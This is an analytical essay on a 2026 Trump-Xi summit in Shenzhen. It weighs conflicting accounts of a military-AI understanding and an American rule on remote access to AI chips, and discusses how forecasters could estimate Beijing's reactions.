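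Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but he described it in two different ways in one interview. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that chooses its own target might violate the first version but comply with the second.

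Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military AI or chips. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so the omission is only weak evidence against Bessent's version. Suppose an analyst thought it 80% likely that the two presidents had reached a real understanding on military AI. If Beijing would have left military AI out of its account 40% of the time when there was an understanding and 95% of the time when there wasn't, the analyst should lower that estimate to about 63%.

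Even if Bessent was entirely right, the understanding may have changed little. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending this to other weapons would be a real step, but in a direction both governments had already taken.

The presidents sounded less alike on global AI regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed it at the same Shenzhen gathering. Xi's words were more cooperative, but China could easily favour general safety talks while opposing any limit on its own companies.

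### Did these events reveal intentions or change them?

The September agreement seems mostly to have revealed an existing willingness to talk, since Beijing had expressed it two months earlier. The dialogue might still change intentions later, because officials who regularly discuss how to test dangerous models may come to see a common problem as well as a competitor. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. If they do, Chinese and American tests might become more similar, which would be better evidence of influence than warm speeches.

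The chip rule also looks like a long-standing American intention. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it long awaited before its release and suggested it could help the department answer its critics. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which may point to a quarrel inside the administration over who was being tough enough. None of this has much to do with anything China did that month.

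Beijing's immediate reaction was mild. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that only days after the rule was announced, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The rule evidently didn't change his plan for the summit. But Xi was hosting a large regional meeting, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, so he had good reasons to be friendly whatever he thought about chips. China's longer-term response could be quite different.

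Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If he is right, we can learn something about the two men from their summits, but little about how their successors would behave.

Knowing when a plan began would be better evidence. If a Chinese ministry had a budget for replacing rented foreign chips before the American rule, the rule can't have caused the plan, though it may have accelerated it. If the budget appeared only afterwards, the plan is more likely to have been a reaction. If Washington later suspended the rule and Beijing cancelled the new spending, that would suggest Beijing was matching American moves, while continued spending would fit either an old aim or a lasting change.

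Forecasters could also record a separate prediction for each choice Washington might make. For example, data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. A forecaster could estimate the chance of Chinese countermeasures by April if Washington refuses most of these licences, and the chance if it grants most of them. Only one of these estimates could be tested, but Washington makes many decisions about chips, tariffs and sanctions. Over enough of them, forecasters could build a record of predicting Chinese reactions to both tough and lenient choices.

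Even then, Washington doesn't make these choices at random. It may refuse licences mainly when relations are already bad, so bad relations could explain both the refusal and China's harsh response. A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing cases in which the decision depended on something unrelated to China, such as a court ruling or a missed deadline. Such a record could show fairly well how Beijing responds to a licence or a tariff, but it would contain no case in which America had stopped training larger models.
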